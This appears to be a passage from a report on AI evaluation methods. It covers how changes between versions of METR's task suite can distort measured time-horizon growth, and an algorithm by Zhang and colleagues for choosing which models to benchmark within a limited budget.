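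Without such links, a change in the test can look like a change in progress. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on two versions of its task suite. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). An analyst who joined the two series could therefore overstate the later growth rate by a fifth. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale would take 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions, assuming they are as noisy and as widely spread as those already tested. Choosing old models from across the whole range of scores could reduce that number. Open-weight models are good candidates because evaluators can keep copies and run them again years later.

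Zhang and colleagues' algorithm chooses which models to test, aiming for the lowest average uncertainty across the range of training compute for a given cost, with a bonus for covering every part of the range. It came close to the full-data result with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with 5% on two benchmarks. Release chains offer less scope for savings, because the study could choose among thousands of partly interchangeable models, whereas skipping a flagship release leaves a gap in its chain. A better way to save is to run, within each release, the few benchmarks that reduce the variance most per dollar, and to spend part of the remaining money on testing old models.
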